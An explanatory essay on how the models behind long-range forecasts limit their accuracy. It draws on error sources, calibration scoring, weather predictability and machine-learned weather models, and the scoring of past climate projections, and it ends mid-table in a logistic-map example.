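# How far long-range technology forecasts are limited by the models behind them

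## What a forecasting model is and how it can fail

Long-range technology forecasts predict, ten or more years ahead, what machines will be able to do, what they will cost and when new capabilities will arrive. Governments use these forecasts to plan power grids, and researchers use them to judge how soon advanced artificial intelligence (AI) might arrive.

Every long-range technology forecast relies on a model, a set of written or unwritten assumptions that turns what people know now into a statement about the future. A forecast can be wrong because someone measured the present badly, because of bad luck, or because the model left out a factor that turned out to matter. Omissions are the hardest to allow for, since forecasters can't estimate the error from a cause they haven't thought of.

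### A hunch is also a model

A forecasting model can be thousands of lines of computer code or a straight line drawn along a graph. An engineer who guesses that fusion power is thirty years off also has a model, though she hasn't written it down. She may be assuming that funding will hold steady and that the remaining problems are about as hard as the ones physicists have already solved.

Epstein (2008) argues in *Why Model?* that anyone who imagines how an epidemic or a war will unfold is running a model, though usually an implicit one. Its assumptions are hidden, and nobody has checked whether they are consistent or what follows from them. Once someone writes the model down, other people can change an assumption and see how the answer changes.

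A model can be wrong even when it is written down, and an expert's hunch may draw on knowledge that no one has put into equations. A good explanation also doesn't always give a good forecast. Epstein's example is plate tectonics, which explains earthquakes but doesn't let anyone predict when and where the next one will happen.

### Five sources of error

*The ecological forecast limit revisited* (2024) represents a forecasting model as M(Y₀, X, θ). Y₀ is the system's starting state, X is the set of outside forces acting on it, and θ (theta) is the set of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the equations. M is the model's structure, which specifies what affects what and how. A forecaster can get any of these four wrong, and chance adds a fifth source of error.

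A forecast of how many electric cars a country will have in 2045 may start from a wrong count of the cars on the road today. This is called starting-state error. In many systems a small starting-state error stays small, but in chaotic ones such as the atmosphere it grows until the forecast is useless.

A model can also have the right form but contain a wrong number, which is called parameter error. For example, it may correctly predict that lower prices raise sales but overstate or understate how much.

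Now suppose the model leaves out charging stations, and a shortage of them holds back sales. This is a structural error, which means that a causal link is missing or wrong, or that an equation is wrong. No choice of parameter values can fix it. Guan, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi‐Model Ensembles in Ecosystem Modeling*, warn that when a model omits a critical process, fitting its parameters to data may not remove the resulting bias.

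Outside inputs are quantities that the model takes as given, such as spending, emissions or policy. If the car forecast assumes a steady fuel tax and parliament doubles it, the forecast will miss even if the model has the effect of fuel taxes exactly right. (If the model has no link at all between fuel taxes and car sales, the same surprise exposes a structural error.)

Even if everything else in a model is correct, its forecast can still be wrong by chance. In *Calibration, Sensitivity and Uncertainty Analysis of Complex Ecological Models*, Malchow and Hartig (2026) distinguish randomness that belongs to the system from uncertainty that better data could in principle reduce. What counts as chance depends on how detailed the model is. For example, a factory fire is chance in a model of national car sales, but perhaps not in a model of that factory's wiring.

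Economists sometimes divide the list differently. *The Implications of Uncertainty for Monetary Policy* (1999), a Reserve Bank of Australia paper, distinguishes a model that never matched the economy from an economy that changes during the forecast period. Both are structural errors, but past data can expose only the first, because the change in the second hasn't happened yet. Free Range Stats' *Why time series forecasts prediction intervals aren't as good as we'd hope* (2016) makes the same distinction for statistical forecasts, where a model that was right for the historical data may stop being right.

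### A worked example: 1,000-fold growth

Suppose a machine becomes useful only once a dollar buys 1,000 times as much computation as it does today. In the forecaster's model, computation per dollar grows by the same factor, g, every year. The wait in years is then ln(1,000) / ln(g).

If g is 2, the wait is about 10 years, since ten doublings multiply the starting amount by 1,024. If g is 3, the wait is about 6.3 years. A forecaster who uses 2 when the true value is 3 has made a parameter error, and the machine arrives about 3.7 years before she expects it.

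Now suppose that computation per dollar doubles every year for four years and then stops growing for good, because the chip design behind the growth has hit a physical limit. It stays at 16 times today's level, and the machine never arrives. The error in the ten-year forecast can't be measured in years, because there is no arrival date to compare it with.

A careful forecaster might respond by admitting more doubt about the growth rate. Here is what that does:

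| Growth factor per year | Years to reach 1,000-fold | Level reached if growth stops after year four |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 17.0 | 5-fold |
| 2 | 10.0 | 16-fold |
| 3 | 6.3 | 81-fold |
| 4 | 5.0 | 256-fold |
| 5 | 4.3 | 625-fold |

Someone who thinks there is an 80% chance that the growth factor lies between 1.5 and 4 will report an 80% chance that the machine arrives in 5 to 17 years. This forecast is less cautious than it looks because it assumes that growth continues until the machine arrives. If growth stops after year four, even a growth factor of 4 falls short of 1,000. Extending the range down to 1.1 doesn't account for that possibility and only adds a date about 72 years away.

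Extending the range of growth factors to 1 adds "never" to the forecast, but for the wrong reason, because a factor of 1 describes a quantity that doesn't grow at all. Four years of steady doubling will rule out that possibility just when growth is about to stop.

What helps is to let the model include a stop. Say there is a 10% chance each year that growth ends permanently. At 2x a year the machine needs ten years of growth in a row, and the probability of that is 0.9 to the power of 10, or about 35%. The forecast becomes a 35% chance of arrival in year ten and a 65% chance of never. The 10% is itself a guess and may be badly wrong, but now it is a parameter, and people can argue about it. (A forecaster can also leave the model alone and adjust the final probability for the chance that the model is wrong.)

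The other sources of error have more ordinary effects in this example. If the true starting level is half of what the forecaster measured, the machine needs one more doubling and takes 11 years instead of 10. If the 2x growth depended on rising research budgets, and a budget freeze cuts it to 1.4x, the wait becomes about 20.5 years. Chance can also change the result. If a coin toss decides each year whether the quantity grows by 1.5x or by 2.67x, it doubles each year on average in the long run. But seven years of faster growth in the first ten bring it to about 3,200 times the starting level, and three bring it to only about 320 times.

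Averaging cancels only the errors that differ from one model to the next, so asking more forecasters doesn't fix a structural problem that their models share. For models with equally large random errors, the formula that Guan and colleagues use for the variance of the average's random error reduces to σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k), where k is the number of models, σ² is the variance of each model's random error, and ρ is the correlation between those errors. With twenty models and a correlation of 0.5, the average still has 52.5% of the error variance of a single model. Any bias common to all twenty, such as having no way for growth to stop, adds to this random error, and averaging doesn't reduce it.

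### Predictions and conditional projections

A prediction is a statement about what will happen, often with a probability attached, such as "The machine will probably arrive within 12 years." A conditional projection is a statement about what will happen if outside inputs follow a stated path, such as "If research budgets keep rising by 20% a year, the machine will arrive in ten years." It leaves open whether budgets will keep rising at that rate.

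The IPCC, the United Nations panel that assesses climate research, draws the same distinction. Its glossary describes a climate prediction as an estimate of how the climate will actually evolve from a particular starting state, while a climate projection depends on a scenario of future emissions that may or may not come about. Malchow and Hartig add that the inputs to a projection have no explicit probabilities. Projections under five scenarios therefore don't form a probability distribution, even though they look like one when they fan out on a chart.

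The projection above doesn't fail just because budgets fall. A fair test puts the actual budgets into the model and compares the result with what happened. But a forecaster who attaches enough conditions can never be wrong, and readers tend to ignore the conditions anyway. Under the definition in the World Bank's climate glossary, a projection becomes a prediction once someone calls it "most likely".

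### Grading stated confidence

Forecasters are easier to grade when they give numerical probabilities than when they say "probably". Calibration is how closely those probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, events that a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. (Modelers also use the word for fitting parameters to data.) In *The Brier score and its decomposition*, Kolassa works through an example with 64 forecasts. Nine of the 12 events given a 75% chance happened, a perfect match, but so did two of the eight events given a 0% chance.

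Calibration isn't everything. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated and no help in deciding when to carry an umbrella. A common way to reward both calibration and the ability to tell one day from another is the Brier score, which Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed for weather forecasts. In its usual modern form it is the average of (f − o)², where f is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible score. (Brier's own version ran from 0 to 2, because he added up the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain".)

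Suppose a forecaster gives three events probabilities of 90%, 70% and 20%, and only the 90% event happens. The squared errors are 0.01, 0.49 and 0.04, and the Brier score is their average, 0.18. Giving every event a probability of 50% would have scored 0.25.

Brier wanted a score that gave forecasters no reason to misstate their beliefs, and squaring the errors achieves this. Someone who thinks an event has a 70% chance expects a score of 0.21 if she says so, and a worse score of 0.30 if she rounds up to 100%.

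For dates and quantities, forecasters often give an 80% interval instead, a range that they think has an 80% chance of containing the outcome. Over many such intervals, about eight in ten should contain the outcome. Width also matters, because an interval from tomorrow to the year 3000 will nearly always contain the outcome but will almost never be useful. Chatfield (1998), in *Prediction Intervals*, points out that the most common method computes the interval as if the best-fitting model were true. He writes that intervals tend to be too narrow because forecasts of new data are often less accurate than the model's fit to old data would suggest. The range of 5 to 17 years in the growth example has this weakness because it depends on the assumption that growth continues.

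Forecasters can test a method without waiting for the future by running a hindcast, in which the method forecasts past years from only the data that preceded them. In *The Critical Need for Hindcast Infrastructure in Climate Science and Sectoral Applications*, Anderson, Arcodia and colleagues describe how climate forecasters use long archives of hindcasts to find and correct for systematic errors in their models.

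IEEE's *Hindcasting*, a reference page from the engineering society, describes two traps. Later information can leak into the test, and a single good run proves little, because a flexible model can match one episode by luck. Leaks are especially hard to prevent with technology, because someone who designs a method today and tests it on mobile phones in the 1990s already knows what happened. In the growth example, a hindcast of the first four years would be perfect.

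### Why a 20-year forecast gives little feedback

A forecaster who states the chance of rain every day gets 365 results a year. Someone who forecasts 20 years ahead waits 20 years for the first result, so a 40-year career allows two consecutive rounds. She can make many forecasts in each round, but their outcomes tend to be correlated. If progress in computing stalls, every forecast that assumed cheap computing fails at once, so fifty wrong forecasts may reflect a single mistaken assumption.

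With so few results, it is hard to tell skill from luck. Suppose a forecaster's 80% intervals contain the outcome only 60% of the time. Out of ten independent intervals, eight or more would still contain the outcome about one time in six, and she would look well calibrated.

Past results also reflect conditions that have since changed. Communications of the ACM's *Don't Feel Bad If You Can't Predict the Future* argues that even models with a good track record deteriorate, because their assumptions are more likely to change over a long period than over a short one. The essay emphasizes human decisions whose timing nobody can calculate, such as whether a community adopts a technology. A good score on forecasts from 2006 is therefore evidence about methods and conditions in 2006. Someone who relies on it for 2046 has to make a further modeling assumption, that the same methods still work.

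Shorter forecasts help, but they test a different part of the model. In the growth example, two-year forecasts would test the growth rate well but give no warning that growth will stop.

### Four questions for any forecast

A reader can compare forecasts from fields as different as weather and AI by asking what the model contained, what it left out, where the error came from, and how the forecaster stated confidence.

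Readers can see what a written model contains, but for a hunch the best evidence is the reasons the expert gave at the time. Omissions need more care, because every model leaves out nearly everything and the important gaps look obvious in hindsight. An omission matters only if including the missing factor would have changed the forecast.

An analyst can trace a forecast's error by rerunning the model with the true starting values and outside inputs. Any remaining error comes from the parameters, the structure or chance. These are harder to separate, and a model that fits after its parameters are adjusted may still have the wrong structure, because a wrong parameter can cancel out a wrong equation. Before the forecast date, there is no error to trace, so the analyst can only test how much the forecast changes when the assumptions change.

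A forecast's confidence affects whether a single outcome can prove it wrong. If a forecaster in 1965 promised a machine by 1985 and that year passed without it, the forecast was wrong. If the forecaster had instead given the machine a 50% chance by then, the forecast might still have been reasonable, and we would need many more forecasts from the same person to find out.

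## Weather forecasts and the limit set by imperfect starting data

In weather forecasting, unlike most kinds of forecasting, scientists know most of the equations. A conventional weather model divides the atmosphere into a grid of cells. It starts from an estimate of the temperature, pressure, wind and humidity in each cell, uses the laws of physics to calculate what these will be a few minutes later, and repeats this step until it reaches the time being forecast.

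These models use simplified formulas to approximate anything smaller than a grid cell, such as a single cloud, and these formulas introduce structural errors. But even a model with perfect equations would eventually fail, because nobody can measure the whole atmosphere exactly.

### Lorenz's rounded number

Edward Lorenz, a meteorologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, discovered how much small errors in the starting data matter while running simulated weather on an early computer. The computer stored one value as .506127 but printed only .506 to save space, and Lorenz typed in the printed number to start a new run. The new forecast differed greatly from the old one. According to the American Physical Society, he first suspected that a vacuum tube had failed.

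Rounding had changed the number by about one part in 4,000. An error that small becomes as large as the number itself after 12 doublings.

Lorenz (1963), in *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow*, showed that this wasn't a quirk of his program. He considered systems whose future depends entirely on their present state, whose values stay within bounds, and which never settle into a repeating cycle. Because its values are bounded, such a system must eventually come very close to an earlier state. If small differences stayed small, it would then follow nearly the same course as before, and so repeat itself. A system that never repeats must therefore amplify small differences, a behavior mathematicians call chaos.

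Lorenz concluded that any error at all in observing the present may make it impossible to predict the distant future. He couldn't say how distant. Science News' *Born half a century ago, chaos theory languished for years* quotes him as saying the limit might be a few days or a few centuries.

### Why better measurements buy less and less time

Chaos alone doesn't set a fixed limit on how far ahead the weather can be forecast. If errors doubled once a day, whatever their size, cutting the starting error to a thousandth of its current size would extend the forecast by about ten days, and cutting it to a thousandth again would add another ten. Forecasters could keep extending the range by making the starting data more accurate.

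In 1969 Lorenz argued that errors in the atmosphere grow faster at smaller scales. A thunderstorm can form and disappear in an afternoon, while a storm system thousands of kilometers wide lasts for days. An error too small for any weather station to detect quickly ruins the forecast of individual clouds, then of thunderstorms, and then of the large storm systems. Later research worked out the physical process, which Selz and Craig (2026) describe in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* Within 6 to 12 hours, tiny errors completely change the pattern of clouds. Waves in the air and winds flowing out of the cloud tops then carry the errors to larger scales, and after about two weeks they affect even planet-sized weather patterns.

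The argument adds up the times an error takes to spread from each scale to the next. In turbulence theory, each of these times is roughly the time an eddy of that size takes to turn over. If the energy of the wind is proportional to k^(−p), where k is the wavenumber (the number of waves that fit into a given distance), the turnover time is proportional to k^(−(3 − p)/2). In the atmosphere, p is about 5/3 at scales below about 400 km. Halving the scale doubles k, which multiplies the turnover time by 2^(−2/3), or about 0.63.

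So if one halving of the distance between measurements lengthens the forecast by some amount, the next halving adds only 0.63 times as much, and the one after that 0.63 times as much again:

| Halvings | Distance between measurements, starting from 400 km | Gain from the latest halving | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 km | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 100 km | 0.63 | 1.63 |
| 3 | 50 km | 0.40 | 2.03 |
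| 5 | 12.5 km | 0.16 | 2.43 |
| 10 | 0.4 km | 0.02 | 2.68 |
| Without end | 0 | 0 | 2.70 |

The total gain approaches 1/(1 − 0.63), or about 2.7 times the first gain, however fine the measurements become. Each halving of the distance between stations quadruples the number needed to cover a given area, so the first five halvings require about 1,000 times as many stations. All later halvings together add only about 0.27 times the first gain.

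If p were 3, the ratio would be 1 instead of 0.63. Each halving would then add the same amount of time, and there would be no limit to how far ahead forecasts could reach. The measured value is close to 3 for weather patterns larger than about 400 km, so better data on large patterns still lengthen forecasts considerably. Selz and Craig found a similar result in ICON, a German physics-based model. Its useful forecasts lengthened steadily as they cut the starting errors to a tenth of today's level, but further cuts helped less and less, and the range leveled off at 12 to 13 days.

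### How far ahead the limit lies

The commonly quoted two-week limit on weather forecasts is older than Lorenz's 1969 argument. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace it to a 1966 report by Charney and colleagues, who found that errors doubled every five days in an early model of the global atmosphere. Vonich and Hakim also point out that Lorenz's 1969 model lacked some of the processes that drive real storms, a criticism Lorenz later accepted.

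Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *What is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?*, tested the limit with a far more detailed model, which the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) used for its daily forecasts. It had grid cells about 9 km wide and more than 900 million grid points. They ran ensembles, which are sets of forecasts that start from slightly different data. Each ensemble had ten 20-day forecasts, and there were six start dates in December 2015 and June 2016. The starting data differed by as much as today's measurement errors in one set of ensembles and by a tenth as much in the other. They also ran one pair of forecasts in an American model with 3 km cells.

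One way to judge a weather forecast is to compare its large-scale pressure pattern about 5.5 km above the ground with the real one. The forecast counts as useful while its departures from the normal pattern have a correlation of at least 0.6 with the real departures. By that standard, current forecasts are useful for about ten days. Cutting the errors in the starting data to a tenth would add up to five more days, but it would improve thunderstorm forecasts much less.

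One of their examples is a cold spell that hit northern Europe in early January 2016. The 15-day forecast from December 24 missed it. Another forecast, whose starting data differed by only a tenth of today's typical error, predicted slightly mild weather in northern Europe and extreme cold across most of the United States, where temperatures were actually normal or a little warm.

Forecasts have moved toward the limit slowly and steadily. Zhang and colleagues, citing a 2015 review by Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet among others, note that the useful range was seven days 30 years earlier, so forecasters have gained about a day per decade. At that rate, gaining the remaining five days would take another 50 years. Hurricane forecasts have improved at a similar pace. In 2016, the average error in a five-day forecast of an Atlantic storm's track was smaller than the two-day error in 1990.

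The experiment measures how fast errors grow inside a model, so the accuracy of its estimate depends on the accuracy of the model. Two other meteorologists, Žagar and Szunyogh, questioned its methods. Sun and colleagues (2020) answered in their *Reply to "Comments on 'What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?'"* that model error is irrelevant, because the limit in question is the one that would remain with a perfect model. That definition is fair, but nobody has a perfect model in which to measure the limit.

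Other simulations give different numbers. Vonich and Hakim cite experiments in which errors stop growing after 17 days in the mid-latitudes and after more than 20 in the tropics. Physics World reports a much higher estimate of about 129 days from researchers at the University of Miami and an affiliated government institute. Part of the disagreement is about definitions, since the limit depends on the region, the size of the weather pattern and how bad a forecast must be before it counts as useless.

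### Forecasting without the equations

Since 2022, machine-learned weather models have matched or beaten the best physics-based models without being given the equations those models solve. A machine-learned weather model is a neural network, a program with millions of adjustable numbers. Its developers give it the state of the atmosphere at one moment and adjust the numbers until its output is close to the state 6 or 24 hours later. To forecast ten days ahead, the network repeatedly takes its own output as its next input.

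The training data are about 40 years of reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model, so the equations influence these networks only through the data. Once trained, the networks also take very little computation to run. In one experiment, a set of three-day forecasts took 16 hours of processor time with Pangu-Weather, a machine-learned model, and 1.3 million hours with the most detailed version of ICON.

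In *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig (2023) tested whether a network that forecasts well also gets the growth of errors right. They started five forecasts from slightly different data and measured how far the winds diverged over three days. With differences as large as today's measurement errors, Pangu-Weather and ICON mostly agreed. When the differences were 1,000 times smaller, they grew rapidly within hours in ICON, as Lorenz's argument predicts. In Pangu-Weather they grew hardly any faster than the large ones, and after three days the variance in winds between the forecasts was about 100,000 times too small. Someone who studied the atmosphere only through Pangu-Weather would conclude that better measurements could extend forecasts indefinitely.

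In their 2026 follow-up, Selz and Craig tested six machine-learned models, and none reproduced the butterfly effect in a physically consistent way. Errors grew quickly at first in some models, but this growth came from numerical noise, partly because graphics chips round numbers more coarsely than ordinary processors. In two models, the fast growth disappeared when they ran on ordinary processors. Selz and Craig saw no sign that this harms daily forecasts, which start with much larger errors. Both of their studies rely mainly on one start date, June 26, 2021. *Butterfly Effect and Predictability of Global AI Weather Models* (Leung, 2026) describes the conclusion as controversial.

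Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, argue that the networks' missing butterfly effect and their good forecasts have the same cause. The training data leave out small, fast processes, so the networks learn the average effect of those processes on large weather patterns but not how they amplify errors. The version of Pangu-Weather that steps forward 24 hours at a time gave forecasts that stayed useful for 9.3 days. When the 1-hour version was run continuously, the growth of small errors was much closer to that in physics-based models, but the forecasts stayed useful for only 2.0 days.

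They found the same trade-off in a simplified mathematical atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Networks trained on every variable at every time step behaved more like the simplified atmosphere, but their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse than those of networks trained only on the slow variables at longer intervals. A model can therefore forecast next week's weather well and still be wrong about how far ahead weather can be forecast.

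### Can better starting data beat two weeks?

Vonich and Hakim used GraphCast, a machine-learned model from Google DeepMind, to search for better starting data. They ran a forecast, compared it with what happened, calculated how each starting value had contributed to the error, changed the values slightly and tried again. Across 732 start times in 2020, this reduced the error at ten days by 86% on average and by at least 77% in every case. For 61 of the start times, they adjusted the starting data to reduce the error over 32 days, and the forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days and showed some skill for 33.

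Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because the method uses the weather it is supposed to predict. They aren't strictly hindcasts either. Vonich and Hakim wanted to show that such starting data exist. They argue that if small errors always ruined a forecast within two weeks, no starting data should work for a month. The changes they made were about as large as the typical errors in real starting data, which supports their argument.

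However, the changes may also have made up for faults in GraphCast. When Vonich and Hakim put the same starting data into Pangu-Weather, the error at four days fell by only 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast.

In a second paper, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) left the starting data alone and adjusted the network instead. This reduced the error over ten days by 76%, almost as much as the 79% they got from adjusting only the starting data. Adjusting both reduced it by 80%. A good fit therefore doesn't show whether the original error came from the measurements or from the model.

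To separate the two, they accepted a change to the starting data only if it also improved Pangu-Weather's forecasts. GraphCast's improvement from the new starting data alone then dropped from 79% to 31%, while Pangu-Weather's rose from 14% to 21%. They now say they are less sure that their 30-day result is evidence of a longer limit, because some of the fit may be overfitting, which means matching one stretch of weather without capturing anything general. Most of the evidence still points to a limit of roughly two weeks for day-to-day weather in the mid-latitudes, though all of it depends on models.

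### Why learning from data works here

Neural networks can forecast weather from past data without finding a day when the whole atmosphere closely matched today's. They can combine patterns from different places, so a storm over Japan helps them forecast a similar one over Canada. Researchers long doubted that anyone could forecast weather from past data alone. Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite an old estimate that it would take 10³⁰ years of records, which assumed forecasters would search for a closely matching day and see what came next.

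Neural networks that forecast weather also have a lot of data to learn from. Forty years of data at six-hour intervals give about 58,000 snapshots of the whole globe. The physics of the atmosphere doesn't change, so what a network learns from the 1980s still holds today. Developers can also score every forecast within days, so they quickly find out which designs work.

The networks do worse when one of these conditions is missing. University of Chicago's *AI is good at weather forecasting. Can it predict freak weather events?* describes research in which neural networks failed to forecast events more extreme than anything in their training data. Physics-based models still do better on extreme weather, according to Carbon Brief's *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts*. They can simulate an unprecedented heatwave because the same equations apply to it.

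Dong and Mengaldo (2026) write in *S2S-JEPA* that recent machine-learned weather models excel for two weeks and then deteriorate, largely because their training rewards them for fine details that nobody can predict that far ahead. Their own network forecasts only slowly changing patterns. It performs about as well as ECMWF's physics-based ensemble and beats it on several measures in weeks five and six.

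### Ensembles and calibrated probabilities

Since forecasters can't remove errors in the starting data, they estimate their effects. ECMWF's physics-based ensemble runs 50 forecasts, each from slightly different starting data consistent with the observations. If 35 of the 50 show rain in Paris on Thursday, the chance of rain is about 70%. The forecasts stay close together when the atmosphere is in a predictable state and spread apart quickly when it isn't, so the stated confidence changes from day to day.

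Those probabilities are calibrated only if the members differ by the right amount. In a well-calibrated ensemble, the real outcome looks like one more member. With 50 members, it should fall outside their range about 2 times in 51, or 4% of the time. If that happens on 20% of days, the ensemble is too narrow and the forecaster is overconfident. Forecasters can check how often it happened across thousands of past forecasts and widen or shift the ensemble accordingly.

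Varying only the starting data often makes the spread of forecasts too small, because the model has errors too. Traditional ensembles therefore also vary the parameters in the formulas for clouds and other small processes. This accounts for errors in those parameters, but all 50 members still lack any important process that the model leaves out.

Some machine-learned models produce ensembles by adding random noise inside the network, so that each run gives a different forecast. Developers train many of these models to minimize the continuous ranked probability score, which adds up the Brier score over every possible threshold. For an ensemble, the score is the average distance between the members and the outcome, minus half the average distance between two members picked at random (the same member can be picked twice). Suppose the temperature will be either 8°C or 12°C. An ensemble with one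 member at each value scores 1 either way. An ensemble with both members at 12°C scores 0 if the temperature is 12°C and 4 if it is 8°C, so it does better than the first ensemble on average only if 12°C has more than a 75% chance.

Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, compared four machine-learned ensembles with ECMWF's. For weather patterns thousands of kilometers across, the spread among forecasts grew realistically. At scales of about 400 km, one of the four started with far too little spread, and it stayed too low. The test covered five days from a single start date, so it can show whether the spread looks physically reasonable but not whether the probabilities are calibrated.

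As the forecast gets longer, the members of a good ensemble drift apart until they differ as much as random days from the same season. The forecast is then just the normal range for the time of year, although long-run averages can still change for reasons unrelated to the starting data.

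## Climate projections and the limit set by imperfect equations

A climate model solves many of the same equations as a weather model, but researchers use it to simulate decades and look at averages instead of particular days. Next July in Paris will almost certainly be warmer than January because the sun will be higher, even though nobody can forecast the temperature on a given day that month. The sun's height is an outside input that shifts the average regardless of individual storms. Over decades, greenhouse gases shift the global average in a similar way.

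### Why averages are easier to project than days

The global average temperature depends mainly on how much energy the planet gains from sunlight and how much it loses to space. Storms carry heat from one place to another but hardly change the total. The simplest climate models reduce this energy budget to one line:

F = λT + Q

F is the forcing, or how much greenhouse gases and other outside factors change the energy budget, in watts per square meter. T is the warming, λ (lambda) is the extra heat the planet sends to space for each degree of warming, and Q is the heat flowing into the oceans. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air gives a forcing of about 3.7. If λ is 1.2, the planet eventually warms by 3.7/1.2, or about 3.1°C. While the oceans are still absorbing 1.3 watts per square meter, the warming is only (3.7 − 1.3)/1.2, or 2.0°C.

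Today's weather doesn't appear in this equation. A small error in the starting data changes the week a storm arrives but has almost no effect on F or λ.

Slow natural swings such as El Niño move heat between the deep ocean and the surface, which can hide or exaggerate a temperature trend for years. Averaging over longer periods removes much of this noise. *The Potential to Narrow Uncertainty in Regional Climate Predictions* (Hawkins and Sutton, 2009) examined climate models in which natural swings typically move the global temperature by about 0.12°C from year to year, but ten-year averages by only about 0.05°C.

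A projection can still be wrong about λ and Q, which depend on clouds, ice and ocean currents, or about F, which depends largely on what people burn.

### How the sources of uncertainty change with the horizon

Hawkins and Sutton measured how much each source of uncertainty contributes. They used 45 projections to the end of the century, one from each of 15 climate models under each of three emissions scenarios. They fitted a smooth curve to each projection and counted the fluctuations around it as natural variability. They counted differences between the models' curves under the same emissions as model uncertainty, which mixes parameter error with structural error. They counted differences between the average curves for the three scenarios as emissions uncertainty.

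In the first decade of regional temperature projections, natural variability accounts for 40% to 60% of the total variance in most places. By the fourth decade, model uncertainty is the largest source of variance almost everywhere, and it exceeds 70% at high latitudes, where the models disagree about how melting ice amplifies warming. By the ninth decade, uncertainty about emissions is the largest source over much of the globe, though model uncertainty still exceeds it near the poles.

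Differences in emissions have little effect on temperature at first because greenhouse gases build up slowly and the climate takes time to respond. The three emissions scenarios, which start in 2000, give nearly the same global temperature until about 2025. After that they separate, and better climate science can't narrow the gap between them.

The total uncertainty grows with time, but for several decades the expected warming grows faster. Measured from the year 2000, the uncertainty in global temperature is smallest relative to the expected warming about 40 years ahead. For the British Isles, where natural swings are larger, the corresponding point is about 65 years ahead. A climate projection for 2040 can therefore be more informative about the direction and rough size of change than a projection for 2010. (This applies to temperature. For rainfall, the models agree less and natural variability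 is larger.)

These shares describe how far the models differ from one another. If all 15 models leave out the same process, none of the three parts includes the resulting error. Hawkins and Sutton say their estimates are probably lower limits, and they name one omitted process, the release of extra carbon that may occur from forests, soils and oceans as the planet warms.

### Scoring the projections made since 1970

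Comparing old projections with what happened is the only way to find errors that models share. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compares 17 projections of global temperature with the temperatures measured after each was published, up to 2017 or the projection's last year. Fourteen of the projections came from 11 papers published between 1970 and 1993, and the other three were the main projections from the first three IPCC reports. Because the projections were published before the measurements were made, the models could not have been adjusted to fit them, as they can be in a hindcast.

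Ten of the 17 projections matched the observed warming, meaning the 95% interval for the difference between projected and observed trends included zero. Four projected too much warming and three too little.

Each projection combined a physical model with an assumption about future forcing. To test the physics alone, Hausfather and colleagues compared the warming per unit of forcing, scaled to a doubling of carbon dioxide: 3.7 × (change in temperature) / (change in forcing). Suppose a model projected 0.9°C of warming from 1.5 watts per square meter of extra forcing, and the world then warmed by 0.6°C from 1.0 watt per square meter. The projected warming was 50% too high, but both ratios come to 2.2°C per doubling, so the error came from the assumed forcing rather than the physics. By this measure, 14 of the 17 projections matched the observations.

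They also gave each projection a skill score, on which 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than forecasting no change at all. These six projections had the most instructive scores:

| Projection | Skill on warming over time | Skill on warming per unit of forcing |
|---|---|---|
| Mitchell, 1970 | 0.91 | 0.41 |
| Rasool and Schneider, 1971 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| Hansen, 1988, high emissions | 0.38 | 0.81 |
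| Hansen, 1988, middle emissions | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| Hansen, 1988, low emissions | 0.66 | 0.28 |
| IPCC, 1990 | 0.63 | 0.86 |

The best-known case is the 1988 projection by the NASA scientist James Hansen, which featured prominently in testimony to the US Congress. His middle scenario, which he thought the most plausible, overestimated later warming by about 54%. Its forcing grew 27% faster than the real forcing, mainly because it assumed too much methane and too many halocarbons, such as CFCs. That explains much of the overestimate. The remainder, roughly 20% too much warming per unit of forcing (1.54 divided by 1.27), is within the margin of error.

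Mitchell's projection had the opposite problem, getting the temperature almost exactly right but failing the test of its physics. In this and several other models of the 1970s, the air warms at once in response to forcing, which amounts to setting Q to zero. This gave too much warming per unit of forcing. The same models included no greenhouse gases other than carbon dioxide, so their forcing was too low. The two errors roughly cancelled, so a check of the temperature alone would have missed both.

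The correction for inputs assumes that temperature and forcing move together, so it fails for Hansen's low-emissions scenario. Forcing in that scenario stopped rising around 2000, but the oceans in the model were still warming in response to earlier forcing, so temperature no longer moved with forcing.

The increase from ten matches to 14 also looks more impressive than it is, since the average skill score was 0.69 on both measures. Uncertainty about the real forcing widens the error margins, which makes a match easier. The 17 projections are also not independent, because three of them come from the same Hansen model.

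Even so, the record is good. A co-author of the study argued on RealClimate (2019), a blog run by climate scientists, that it should raise confidence that current models are right "for mostly the right reasons". The early projections are especially good evidence because many people in the 1970s thought the world had been cooling for decades. Extending that trend would have given the wrong direction, but the modelers correctly projected warming because their equations included its main cause.

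### A slightly wrong equation

Global temperature may be an unusually easy case. Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014), in *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*, argue that a tiny error in the form of a model's equations can ruin a forecast's probabilities, and that forecasters have no good defense against it. Their example is a pond of fish that breed every week. The variable r is the fish density as a fraction of the maximum the pond can hold, so it lies between 0 and 1.

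A forecaster whom they call the Freshman uses a well-known equation, the logistic map:

next week's density = 4r(1 − r)

The true equation mixes in a small extra term:

next week's density = 0.9 × 4r(1 − r) + 0.1 × (16/5) × r(1 − 2r² + r³)

If y is the Freshman's answer for next week, the true answer simplifies to y − 0.02y(1 − y). He is therefore never wrong by more than 0.005 in a single week, and the two curves are hard to tell apart on a graph.

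Now give him a perfect measurement of the starting density, say 0.2, and let him apply his equation again and again:

| Week | Freshman's forecast | True density |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 2 | 0.922 | 0.925 |
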